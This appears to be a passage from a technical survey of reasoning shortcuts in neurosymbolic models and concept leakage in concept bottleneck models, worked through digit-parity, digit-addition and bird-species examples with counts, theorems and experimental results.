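When the model learns the rule, the missing pairs more than double the number of shortcuts and add a new kind, in which the concepts are correct but the rule is wrong. A model that recognizes every digit has four cells without a training signal, and 15 of the 16 ways to fill them are wrong. Multiplying by the 48 ways to name and order the concepts gives 720 shortcuts of this kind. With ten digits there are 25 such cells, so a model that recognizes every digit could still learn any of $2^{25} - 1 = 33{,}554{,}431$ wrong rules without losing training accuracy.

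All 110,592 shortcuts from the full data set remain, because a solution that fits 16 labels also fits 12 of them. The 135,888 new ones fit the training data but mislabel at least one missing pair. They make up 55% of the total, but that share again includes many duplicates. If one ignores the cells that no pair of digits, inside or outside the training data, can reach, 1,032 distinct shortcuts mislabel at least one missing pair and only 120 label them all correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues' weaker claim, that joint shortcuts make failure on unseen data more likely, therefore fits this case well if each distinct solution gets equal weight.

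### The difficulty of counting in general

The unintended solutions for the parity task are easy to count because digits of the same parity are interchangeable. Most rules lack this structure. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) analyse how hard the problem is in general when the rule is given.

A task can be described by a finite set of network outputs, a finite set of concept labels, and a list of constraints on how the outputs may be matched with the labels. A shortcut is any unintended matching that satisfies every constraint. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The labels of the first and last outputs must sum to 3, and so must the labels of the middle two. Eight one-to-one matchings satisfy both constraints, so there are seven shortcuts.

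Takemura and colleagues prove three results about such tasks:

| Problem | Complexity | Comparable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a task has no shortcuts | coNP-complete | Showing that no assignment satisfies a logical formula |
| Count the shortcuts | #P-complete | Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula |
| Find the smallest repair | NP-hard | Covering a set with as few given subsets as possible |

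The first result reflects how much easier it is to prove that a task has a shortcut than to rule shortcuts out. Presenting one shortcut is enough, and anyone can quickly check that it satisfies the constraints. Nobody knows a comparably short form of proof that works for every task without shortcuts. The hardness proof works by translating a logical formula into constraints so that each assignment satisfying the formula becomes one shortcut. A fast method for certifying that tasks have no shortcuts would therefore also quickly identify unsatisfiable formulas. Since the translation preserves the number of solutions, it also proves the second result, which helps to explain why published counts for larger tasks are often estimates.

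In the third result, a repair adds constraints that fix some outputs to their true labels. Finding the smallest sufficient set from a list of candidates is hard, but a simple greedy procedure always finds a sufficient set if given enough time. It finds a shortcut, fixes one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until no shortcuts remain. In the example with four outputs, fixing the second output to 1 also forces the third to 2, which leaves two matchings. Fixing the first output to 0 then leaves only the intended one.

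These are worst-case results, and small tasks can be much easier. Takemura and colleagues ran their checker on eight benchmark tasks, and each took about half a second or less, although the checker stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts. Greedy repair was less predictable. It needed one or two added constraints on the four digit and logic tasks based on MNIST. On BDD-OIA, a driving task with 21 outputs, it needed 21 constraints, which amounts to labelling every concept. On SDD-OIA, another driving task, it failed within the limit of 100 rounds. However, for the tasks not based on MNIST, the researchers derived the constraints from only two to eight synthetic examples. A full training set would impose more constraints and could have fewer shortcuts.

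All three theorems concern explicit constraints. Takemura and colleagues exclude systems without them and present their work as a complement to the theory of joint shortcuts, so the theorems alone do not establish how hard it is to count solutions when the rule is learned.

Their main analysis also considers only one-to-one matchings, on the grounds that each concept should normally belong to one output. This removes many shortcuts. On the MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark, their checker found 35 shortcuts when outputs could share a label and one when they could not. In the four-digit parity task with a learned rule, the same restriction would remove all 110,592 joint shortcuts if every pair occurs in training, because each merges digits. If the (even, odd) pairs are missing, it would leave the 720 that have correct concepts and a wrong rule.

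## Digit addition and the conditions for a unique solution

Bortolotti and colleagues check their theory on MNIST-Add, where a model must predict the sum of two digits. This task has no joint shortcuts if the model processes the two digits separately and all 100 pairs occur in training. The model cannot merge 3 and 7, for example, because replacing a 3 with a 7 always changes the sum. It could merge them if it only had to predict whether the sum is even or odd. All the joint shortcuts for that parity task merge digits when training covers every pair.

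The extractor $a$ cannot give two different digits $d$ and $e$ the same value. If it did, then for any digit $x$, the pairs $(d, x)$ and $(e, x)$ would lead to the same cell of the learned table. The training labels would require that cell to hold both $d + x$ and $e + x$, which are different numbers. For example, if 3 and 7 shared a value, one cell would have to hold both 5, for the pair (3, 2), and 9, for the pair (7, 2). The ten digits therefore use all ten values.

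The extractor can therefore only rename the digits, and the learned rule has to undo the renaming. If the model uses the value 8 for images of a 1 and the value 1 for images of an 8, the pair (1, 5) reaches the table as (8, 5), and the cell for (8, 5) must hold a 6. Each of the 100 cells belongs to exactly one pair of digits, so the labels determine the whole table. There are 10! ways to rename the digits and two orders to store them in, so there are 7,257,600 optimal solutions. All of them have the intended semantics, so the count in Theorem 3.6 is zero.

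### From definite answers to probabilities

Theorem 3.6 counts only solutions with definite concepts and labels, but trained networks output probabilities. Theorem 3.9 shows that, under the same two assumptions about the data, if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, then every maximum-likelihood model with a "peaked" inference layer has the intended semantics. For such models, there is no need to search for probabilistic shortcuts separately.

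Bortolotti and colleagues call this peakedness extremality and state it as Assumption 3.8. It concerns an extractor that hesitates between two concept vectors, $c$ and $c'$, for which the inference layer would choose different labels. For every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the layer must satisfy

$$\max_y \omega\big(\lambda \mathbb{1}\{C = c\} + (1-\lambda) \mathbb{1}\{C = c'\}\big)_y < \max\Big(\max_y \omega(\mathbb{1}\{C = c\})_y,\; \max_y \omega(\mathbb{1}\{C = c'\})_y\Big)$$

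The left side is the layer's confidence in its most probable label when the extractor splits its probability between two concept vectors. The right side is the higher of the two confidences the layer has when the extractor puts all its probability on one vector or the other. The left side must always be smaller than the right.

Suppose the extractor gives probability 0.7 to the digit pair (7, 2) and 0.3 to (7, 3). A probabilistic-logic layer such as DeepProbLog's then gives the sum 9 a probability of 0.7 and the sum 10 a probability of 0.3. If the correct sum is 9, the log-likelihood is about −0.36, below the maximum of 0, so training favours an extractor that puts all its probability on one pair. A layer that looks up only the most probable pair would instead return 9 with probability 1, and the training loss would no longer penalize the 0.3 on the wrong pair. A model with this layer can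 reach the optimal likelihood while its concept predictions remain uncertain, even though addition has no deterministic shortcuts.

The proof of the theorem has three steps:

1. The optimal likelihood requires probability 1 for the correct label on every concept vector in the support, so the learned rule must give definite labels.
2. An uncertain map $\alpha$ is a mixture of definite maps. The proof considers a mixture of two and argues that, without deterministic shortcuts, only one of them can fit the learned rule. The other must lead to a wrong label for at least one true concept vector.
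3. The extractor can produce the mixture for that vector in two ways. It may give definite answers that vary with the handwriting, in which case it gets the label wrong on some images. Or it may spread its probability on individual images, in which case extremality keeps the label's probability below 1. Neither model is optimal.

The second step needs more than the theorem states, because two intended solutions can share a rule. In digit addition, for example, a model can store the digits in their original order or in reverse, and the same table works for both because 7 + 2 = 2 + 7. If the model gives probability 0.5 to each of (7, 2) and (2, 7), it predicts 9 with certainty. Extremality does not exclude this mixture, because it applies only to vectors with different labels. But the model's first concept is sometimes the first digit and sometimes the second, so it lacks the intended semantics.

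This problem disappears if each image has a fixed slot, as when a model always stores its reading of the first image as the first concept. For addition with a probabilistic-logic layer, the result can then be proved directly. Each digit has a set of values to which the extractor gives positive probability for at least one image of that digit. Every cell that the model can reach must hold the correct sum, so by the earlier argument the sets for two different digits cannot overlap. There are ten non-empty sets and only ten values, so each set contains exactly one value and the extractor is definite.

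### Which inference layers are peaked

Probabilistic logic always satisfies extremality. Its output for a mixture is the weighted average of its outputs for the two pure cases. If those outputs have different most likely labels, the average is less peaked than the more peaked output. This result applies to DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and variants that learn the table instead of being given it.

Deep Symbolic Learning learns a table together with its extractor, and picks the most probable concept values before looking them up in the table. This resembles the lookup layer that allowed blurred concepts, but Bortolotti and colleagues count the picking step as part of the extractor, so the table receives only definite concept vectors and the assumption holds. The theorem then applies to the values the system picks, but not to the probabilities it picks them from.

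Concept bottleneck models usually end in a linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In the version the theory covers, the layer has a weight $w_c^y$ for every concept vector $c$ and label $y$. Given a mixture of concept vectors, the layer averages their weights before the softmax is applied. A softmax with finite weights never outputs exactly 1, so such a model can approach the optimal likelihood but never reach it.

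Averaging before the softmax can also make the layer predict a sum that matches neither candidate pair. Suppose the scores for the sums 9, 10 and 11 are 10, −50 and 0 when the extractor gives (7, 2) probability 1, and −50, 10 and 0 when it gives (7, 3) probability 1. In both cases the layer gives the correct sum a probability of about 0.99995. If the extractor gives each pair probability 0.5, the scores become −20, −20 and 0, and the layer predicts 11 with a probability above 0.99999999. The layer's highest probability is therefore larger for the mixture than for either pair alone, which violates extremality.

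Definition E.1 excludes such cases. It calls a bottleneck model log(M)-deterministic, for a number $M$ larger than the number of labels minus one, if two conditions hold for every concept vector:

- the score of the top label exceeds the score of every other label by at least $\log M$;
- the scores of the other labels differ from one another by at most $\log M$.

The first condition makes the layer put nearly all its probability on one label. With $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels, the top label has probability at least $1 / (1 + (|\mathcal{Y}| - 1)/M)$. For the 19 possible sums, $M = 18{,}000$ requires a score lead of about 9.8 and guarantees a probability of at least 0.999. The second condition stops a third label from overtaking both favourites. The scores in the example fail it because the top label leads by only 10 while the other two are 50 apart. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the two conditions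 together imply extremality.

Ordinary training does not enforce either condition, so the researchers also tested a bottleneck model trained on addition for 150 epochs, which reached an average test loss of 0.088. They tested mixtures of digit pairs with different sums. Extremality held for 95% of these combinations, and in the rest the mixture exceeded the limit by at most 0.0014. These violations are small, but the theorem does not cover layers that are only nearly peaked.

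### Every combination must occur in training

Bortolotti and colleagues do not work out which tasks have a zero count, but their definitions imply that when the model can learn any rule, every combination of concepts must occur in training for the count to be zero. If a combination is missing, a model with perfect concepts can still learn the wrong output for it, as with the missing (even, odd) pairs in the parity task.

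For example, if the addition data lacks only the pair (4, 7), the other 99 pairs still force the extractor to keep all ten digits distinct, but the cell for (4, 7) can hold any of the 18 wrong sums. Each of the 7,257,600 ways to name and order the digits then allows 18 wrong rules, for a total of 130,636,800 joint shortcuts.

The model needs far fewer training pairs when the rule is given. If a shared extractor is used with true addition, the ten doubles from (0, 0) to (9, 9) are enough to identify every digit, because $a(d) + a(d) = 2d$ implies $a(d) = d$. When the model learns the rule, the doubles still ensure that all digits get different values, since ten different labels require ten different cells in the rule table. The doubles therefore identify the concepts up to renaming, but they leave the other 90 cells undetermined.

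Even when a model is given the rule, it can learn the wrong concepts if it has too little data. Marconato and colleagues describe a training set with only two pairs, a 4 and a 5 with sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with sum 5. An extractor that reads these four digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4 gets both sums right. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong.

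Full coverage is rarely possible outside small tasks. The driving task BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which form $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ combinations. Its training set has nearly 16,000 images, so it covers less than 1% of the combinations. In Clevr, a collection of computer-rendered scenes, each object has one of 96 combinations of shape, colour, material and size. Scenes with two to four objects allow $96^2 + 96^3 + 96^4 = 85{,}828{,}608$ combinations, but Bortolotti and colleagues trained on 6,000 images.

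Some of the missing combinations do not matter in practice. In BDD-OIA, for example, a road cannot be both clear and blocked by a car, so a wrong label for that combination would never affect a driver. The wrong label would still count as a joint shortcut, because the definition requires the correct rule on all combinations. A wrong label could matter a great deal for combinations that are rare but possible. Developers can reduce the required coverage by restricting the rules the model may learn, but the guarantee then depends on whether the true rule is among those allowed.

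### Every value must make a difference

Even with full coverage, the solution is not unique if two values $d$ and $e$ of a concept always give the same label, whatever the other concepts are. The extractor can then output $d$ for both, and the true rule still gives the correct label every time. So each pair of values of a concept must lead to different labels for at least one setting of the other concepts. In parity, 3 and 7 fail this requirement because both are odd.

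The number of labels alone does not determine whether a task has joint shortcuts. Parity has two labels and a vast number of joint shortcuts. Predicting whether the sum of two digits is at least 10 also takes two labels, but this task has no joint shortcuts when training includes all 100 pairs. For any two different digits, some third number from 0 to 9 gives exactly 10 when added to the larger digit and less than 10 when added to the smaller. For example, adding 3 to 7 gives 10, but adding 3 to 5 gives 8. The labels therefore distinguish all ten digits.

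Sharing one extractor between the images makes the requirement easier to meet. Suppose the label is the first digit. If the model has a separate network for each image, the second network can output the same value for every digit without affecting the predicted label. With a shared extractor, the model must distinguish all ten digits in the first image to predict the label, so it also distinguishes them in the second.

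If the model processes each concept separately, full coverage and distinguishable values together guarantee a zero count. The proof is the same as for addition. Because the values are distinguishable, the extractor cannot merge them and can only rename them. Full coverage then determines every cell of the table.

### The extractor must keep the concepts apart

These guarantees fail if the extractor processes all the concepts at once. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* describes a network that outputs (8, 2) for every pair of images with sum 10, which gets the sum right without identifying either digit. Nine digit pairs sum to 10, and an extractor could map each one to any of the nine, so there are $9^9 = 387{,}420{,}489$ possible mappings for this sum. Multiplying the counts for all the sums gives about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ optimal extractors under the given addition rule.

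If the model also learns the rule, even the most informative labels cannot repair this. Suppose an object can be red or not and round or not, and each of the four combinations has its own label. The extractor must then keep the four combinations distinct, but it can encode them as it likes. Compare two of the possible codes:

| Red, round | Swap the concepts, then flip the first value | Keep red, and replace round with "exactly one of the two holds" |
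|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

A learned table can decode either code and predict every label correctly. The code in the middle column is a permitted renaming, because each learned concept corresponds to one true concept. The code in the last column is a joint shortcut, because its second concept depends on both colour and shape. Two binary concepts have $4! = 24$ one-to-one codes, and only $2! \times 2! \times 2 = 8$ are permitted renamings. The other 16 are joint shortcuts whatever the labels are.

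The gap between the number of one-to-one codes and the number of permitted renamings grows quickly with the number of values. One Clevr object has 96! one-to-one codes, or about $10^{150}$, but only 1,935,360 permitted renamings. So if both the extractor and the rule are unrestricted, a task with two or more concepts never meets the premise of Theorem 3.9. The theorem is useful only when the architecture or another restriction prevents the model from mixing concepts.

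Digits are easy to process separately because each has its own image. Separate objects can also be processed this way, as in the Clevr experiments, where Bortolotti and colleagues first crop each object from the scene. But an object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so cropping cannot separate them. In a driving scene, the concepts "road clear" and "obstacle" likewise depend on the same part of the image.

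Independent component analysis and causal representation learning address a related problem, recovering hidden variables from observed data. Researchers in these fields usually call a method identifiable if its optimal solutions differ only in the order and scale of the variables. The intended semantics in Definition 3.3 apply the same idea to discrete concepts. Concepts can still be reordered, renaming values replaces rescaling, and the learned rule has to match. This excludes the code that mixes colour and shape for the same reason that identifiability excludes a mixture of two hidden variables.

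### Nearly optimal models

Theorem 3.9 covers only models with exactly the maximum likelihood on the full data distribution, which no finite training run guarantees. For a shared classifier and a given addition rule, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) prove in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* that a model with only a few wrong sums also has only a few wrong digits.

Suppose the classifier misreads a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the digit images. If two images are drawn independently, it misreads exactly one with probability $2\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)$, and their sum is then always wrong. A very small error on sums therefore means that $\varepsilon$ is close to 0 or close to 1. Pairs of the same digit rule out the second possibility, because reading two 7s as 3s gives 6 instead of 14. Near the optimum, an error of 2% on sums corresponds to an error of about 1%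 on digits, similar to the 0.98 and 0.99 that DeepProbLog scored in Bortolotti and colleagues' addition experiment.

The guarantee is weaker for products, since misreading one digit doesn't change the product when the other digit is 0. For two digits, Wang and colleagues bound the digit error by a constant times the square root of the error on products. With more digits, the square root is replaced by a higher-order root, so the model has to predict products more accurately to guarantee the same digit accuracy.

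Their condition for learning from any data distribution is that doubles of different digits must have different labels. In one respect, this is stricter than requiring a count of zero joint shortcuts, because the count assumes that all 100 digit pairs occur. Deciding whether a sum is at least 10 fails their condition, because (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same label. If the data contained only images of a 1, a classifier could call them all 2 without making a label error.

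Wang and colleagues also prove a result for unknown rules, provided that the learner chooses the rule from a suitable class. Their example is a weighted sum of two digits with unknown weights. For any two different digits, no rule in this class gives the same output for all their combinations, so confusing the two digits changes at least some outputs. An unrestricted table could hold the same number in all the relevant cells, and the confusion would then have no effect on the output. The result also assumes that the classifier already recognizes each digit correctly at least some fixed fraction of the time, which excludes many of the renamings that Definition 3.3 would accept.

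### Noisy labels and the choice of concepts

The theorem also requires noise-free labels. Suppose an annotator adds the digits but mistakes a 2 for a 3 one time in ten. One optimal model recognizes every digit and stores the annotator's errors as probabilities in its table. Another uses exact addition, but its extractor reads each 2 as a 2 with probability 0.9 and as a 3 with probability 0.1. Both reproduce the label distribution perfectly, but only the first has the right concepts. The first step of the proof fails for pairs that contain a 2, because an optimal model must spread its probability over more than one sum.

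A count of zero joint shortcuts also depends on the chosen list of concepts. Some people write a 7 with a bar through it, so barred and plain sevens could be treated as different concept values. The sum never depends on the bar, so a model that merges the two would then be a joint shortcut, although with the usual ten digits the designer wants them merged. If the list is too coarse, the concepts no longer determine the label and the theorem does not apply.

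The theory also assumes that the model has the same set of concept values as the data. If a digit classifier has eleven output units, the counting argument for addition allows one digit to use two of them. The model could learn one unit for sevens with a bar and another for sevens without, and still predict every sum correctly. Definition 3.3 does not allow this split, because a renaming must pair the values one to one. Designers therefore need to know the right number of values before training, which may be difficult if they are trying to discover the concepts from data.

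### Whether training finds the solution

Identifiability describes the best possible solutions, but gradient descent may not reach them. Wang and colleagues trained several systems on weighted sums of two digits, with unknown weights between 1 and 5 and no digit labels. DeepProbLog and two similar systems, NeuroLog and NeurASP, learned to recognize 96% to 98% of the digits from 4,000 training examples. A system based on abductive learning recognized 9% after training on 10,000 examples, about the same as guessing. Marconato and colleagues note that abductive learning is more prone to getting stuck in poor local solutions, which may explain the difference.

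Longer sums were harder for the successful systems too. With three digits, NeuroLog's accuracy fell to 61%, but it rose to 97% when the researchers first trained the classifier on 16 labelled digits. In theory, those labels were not needed to rule out other solutions, so they probably helped mainly by giving the classifier a better starting point.

Even on plain addition, a model can predict sums accurately without having learned the intended rule. When Bortolotti and colleagues removed a small loss term that encourages a bottleneck model to use all its concept values, the model still averaged an F1 score of 0.98 on sums, but only 0.37 on the learned rule. This does not contradict the theorem, because the model's average loss of 0.26 was well above the optimum and its softmax layer may not have been peaked.

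## Concept bottleneck models whose scores carry extra information

The counts of joint shortcuts assume that the extractor gives each concept one definite value. Most concept bottleneck models instead pass graded scores, such as 0.7 for "black wings", to the inference layer. A graded score can hold more information than a yes-or-no answer, including information about the label or other concepts. This is called concept leakage, and it can occur even when every training image has correct concept labels.

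### Four species in one score

Suppose a model has to tell apart four bird species, A, B, C and D, using the single concept "black wings". A and B lack black wings, while C and D have them, so a correct yes or no leaves two candidates. The extractor can instead encode the species in its score $p$ by outputting 0 for A, 1/3 for B, 2/3 for C and 1 for D.

An ordinary linear layer with a softmax can decode these scores. Give each species an anchor $t$ equal to its score, and let the layer compute the following logit (the number that goes into the softmax) for each species:

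$$K\left(tp - \tfrac{t^2}{2}\right) = \tfrac{K}{2}\,p^2 - \tfrac{K}{2}\,(p-t)^2$$

The left side is a weight times $p$ plus a constant, so a linear layer can compute it. On the right side, the first term is the same for every species, so the species whose anchor is nearest to $p$ gets the highest logit. With $K = 180$, the logits are:

| Image | Score $p$ | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C | Logit for D |
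|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **0** | −10 | −40 | −90 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | **10** | 0 | −30 |
| C | 2/3 | 0 | 30 | **40** | 30 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 50 | 80 | **90** |

The correct species leads by 10 in every row, which gives it a probability above 0.9999.

Checking the concept by rounding the score at 0.5 reveals no mistakes, because A and B round to "no" and C and D round to "yes". But if the model rounds the score before passing it to the inference layer, the layer predicts A for both A and B, and D for both C and D. If the species are equally common, it is then right half the time, and no other inference layer could do better with a single yes or no.

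The code also makes corrections harmful. An image of species C gets a score of 2/3. If a user sees that the wings are black and sets the score to 1, the prediction changes from the correct species, C, to D.

Concept labels discourage this code but may not prevent it. If the concept loss is cross-entropy, the code has a concept loss of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ on images of B and C and 0 on A and D, for an average of 0.20. It also reduces the average label loss from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to almost 0. In joint training, leakage therefore lowers the total loss as long as the weight λ on the concept loss is below about 3.4. A finer code with the scores 0, 0.01, 0.99 and 1 has an average concept loss of only 0.005 and lowers the total loss up to a λ of about 138, although the layer then needs $K = 200{,}000$ to keep the same lead.

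A model can also spread the code over several concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give an example in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. An animal classifier could score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts cannot separate them, but the inference layer can do so by comparing the two scores.

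### Early experiments, 2021–2022

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training models to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. For comparison, they trained a "concept oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. Depending on the concept, the oracle's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, while the jointly trained model's was between 0.44 and 0.50. The joint model predicted the grade better than the true concept allowed, so its score must have carried other information.

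Sequential and independent training gave errors close to the oracle's, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to get the benefits of a bottleneck. The sequential models matched or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, by up to 0.09, even though sequential training had also seemed safe because it finishes the extractor before using the task labels.

In the same year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak information. Their task was to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concept labels were "no" for every image and a model using the true concepts could only guess. A second network, trained on the concept extractor's scores, still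 predicted parity with 69% accuracy. Their explanation is that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also records where the image lies among the others. This extreme design shows that such leakage is possible, but not how large it usually is.

Concept scores can also leak label information when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random hyperplanes in pixel space and treated the side each image fell on as a concept. With 100 of these concepts, parity could be predicted with 92% accuracy from the graded scores, but only 78% from the true yes-or-no values. A network given the pixels directly reached 99%. High label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are relevant to the task.

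Leakage can also make up for a concept that is missing from the list. In another of their tests, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had units for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues put this limit at about 83%, but their own network trained on the two true concepts reached 75%. Jointly trained bottleneck models exceeded 90% when the weight on the concept loss was 0.1 or less. Either unit's score could also partly predict the missing third concept, although the three concepts were independent in the data.

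Havasi and colleagues compared graded and hard concepts on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. A hard model passes only yes-or-no values to the inference layer. In the concept column of the table below, an image counts as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Graded, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
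| Graded, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Graded, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Graded, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first and fourth rows have almost the same concept accuracy, but their species accuracy differs by ten percentage points, so concept accuracy alone cannot reveal leakage. Havasi and colleagues revealed it by intervention, replacing predicted concepts with true ones. The sequential and joint models then became less accurate, while the independent and hard models improved.

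These concepts already determine the species, so a missing concept cannot explain the leakage here. The comparison between graded and hard models is not entirely fair, because the hard models had a two-layer inference network and the graded ones had a linear layer. On the other data set, hospital records with 22 concepts, leakage helped less, and the best graded model was only 1.4 points more accurate than the plain hard one.

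### Measuring leakage in bits

Recent work defines leakage through mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) distinguishes two forms. Write $C_i$ for a true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ for the model's representation of it and $Y$ for the label. Then

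$$\text{task leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), \qquad \text{inter-concept leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

If the four bird species are equally common, the true wing concept carries 1 bit about the species and the score carries 2, so the task leakage is 1 bit. Rounding the score reduces the leakage to zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on the related terms "sufficient" and "minimal". A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a variable, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The bird score is sufficient for the wing concept but far from minimal.

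These quantities are hard to estimate for trained networks, especially when each concept is a long vector instead of a single score. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested one estimator in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, mostly on synthetic data where they could control the leakage. The leakage they measured depended strongly on the number of input features and concepts. The estimator uses a classifier, and the stability of its estimates depended on which one they chose. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Their tests on jointly trained bottleneck models were preliminary.

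*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two published measures of leakage for four kinds of model. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, scored about twice as high, at 0.098 and 0.024, and a probabilistic variant scored highest, at 0.108 and 0.041. These figures come from a single training run per model, so they support at most a rough ranking.

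The fourth model, ECBM, scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score therefore does not mean that the concepts explain the prediction.

The measures can also miss wrong concepts. Suppose the bird model gives a score of 0 to species A and C, and 1 to B and D. This score carries 1 bit about the species, as much as the true wing concept does, so the measured task leakage is zero. Yet the score contains no information about the wings. Checking concept accuracy would catch this error, since the score would be right only half the time.

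### Leakage and joint shortcuts compared

The parity extractor, which reduces each digit to its remainder when divided by 2, also scores zero on both leakage measures. When all 100 digit pairs are equally common, neither a digit nor its remainder carries any information about the other digit or the parity of the sum. If the (even, odd) pairs are missing, a digit carries some information about both, but its remainder carries exactly the same amount.

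Leakage adds information to a concept, whereas this joint shortcut removes it. Leakage needs graded scores or spare dimensions, and can occur even with complete concept labels. Joint shortcuts can occur even when concepts have definite values, but complete concept labels rule out shortcuts in which the model learns the wrong concepts.

Some models have both problems. Suppose the four species differ in two yes-or-no concepts, wing colour and size, and each species has its own combination. A model trained without concept labels could put the four-valued code in the first score and leave the second at 0. The first score then leaks information about size, and the second carries no information. Because of the softmax, this model only approaches the optimal likelihood as $K$ grows, so it is not strictly a joint shortcut.

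Both problems arise only if the inference layer can adapt to the extractor's code. If a person supplies the rule and the layer treats a score of 1/3 as a probability, the layer mixes the labels for "no" and "yes" and cannot select a third species. A learned rule has the same limit if the layer averages probabilities, as a probabilistic-logic layer does. Such a layer stores one label distribution for "no" and one for "yes", so it can never give a species more probability than the higher of its two stored values. The stored values add up to 2, so the highest probabilities the four species can reach average at most 1/2. Such a learned table therefore blocks the bird code, but it can still decode the parity extractor.

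The linear layer can decode the bird code because it averages logits before the softmax. Definition E.1, which Bortolotti and colleagues use to identify linear layers that behave like peaked ones, excludes this layer. The definition applies only to the definite scores 0 and 1, which are the top and bottom rows of the logit table. In both rows the gap between the largest logit and the next is 10, so $\log M$ can be at most 10. The other three logits have a spread of 80, from −90 to −10 in the top row and from 0 to 80 in the bottom row, so the second condition requires $\log M$ to be at least 80. A larger $K$ does not remove this conflict, since the gap is $K/18$ and the spread is $4K/9$, always eight times as much.

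The layer satisfies the extremality inequality. Its confidence is about 0.99995 at scores of 0 and 1 and lower everywhere in between, but it is still 0.99991 at 1/3 and 2/3. As $K$ grows, all four values approach 1, so training barely discourages the intermediate scores. The identifiability theorem does not rule out a model that uses them, because it covers only models that reach the maximum likelihood.

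### What the remedies do to joint shortcuts

The four-digit parity task is a convenient test of whether a remedy for leakage also removes joint shortcuts. The counts below are for a model with one shared extractor and a learned table, and they use the definitions of Bortolotti and colleagues.

| Remedy | Joint shortcuts, all 16 pairs | Joint shortcuts, (even, odd) pairs missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110,592 | 246,480 |
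| Hard concepts | 110,592 | 246,480 |
| Independent training with full concept labels | 0 | 15 |
| Perfect reconstruction of the concepts | 0 | 720 |

**Hard concepts** remove graded codes such as the one for the four species. They don't reduce the number of joint shortcuts, because the counts already assume definite values. Deep Symbolic Learning passes only definite values to its table, but it merged most of the digits in Bortolotti and colleagues' parity experiment. Hard concepts can also carry more information than intended, as the 78% accuracy with random yes-or-no concepts shows.

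A hard model also loses some accuracy, partly because it predicts each concept separately and cannot learn that "fur" and "scales" never occur together. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive version solves this by predicting each concept from the image and the concepts before it. On the bird data it nearly matched the best graded model, but judging by their reported times, it took 4.6 hours to train, compared with 53 minutes for a graded model.

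**Independent training** leaves the scores graded, but the inference layer learns only from true concept values, so it never learns to decode intermediate scores. It is the strongest remedy in the table because it supervises both parts of the model. The 15 remaining shortcuts are the wrong ways to fill the four cells for the missing pairs. Independent training requires annotations and gives up the accuracy that leakage provides, which is a serious loss when the concept list is incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent model identified 48% of the birds.

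**Side channels** are unnamed units added to carry information that the concept list leaves out. In principle, the model can then predict accurately without leaking that information through the named concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in their task with a missing third concept, but the extra unit did not reliably represent that concept, and the named scores still leaked. Havasi and colleagues had more success with yes-or-no side units. With incomplete concept lists, their model was as accurate as one that leaks, and correcting its concepts still improved its predictions.

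One likely reason for the difference is that Havasi and colleagues trained the inference layer on the true values of the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga made this a general remedy by adding a loss term that penalizes wrong labels when the model receives the true concepts. With this term, a model with 22 named bird concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73% of the birds, and its concept scores were about as accurate as those of the independent model. Without it, large models of this type hardly responded to corrections.

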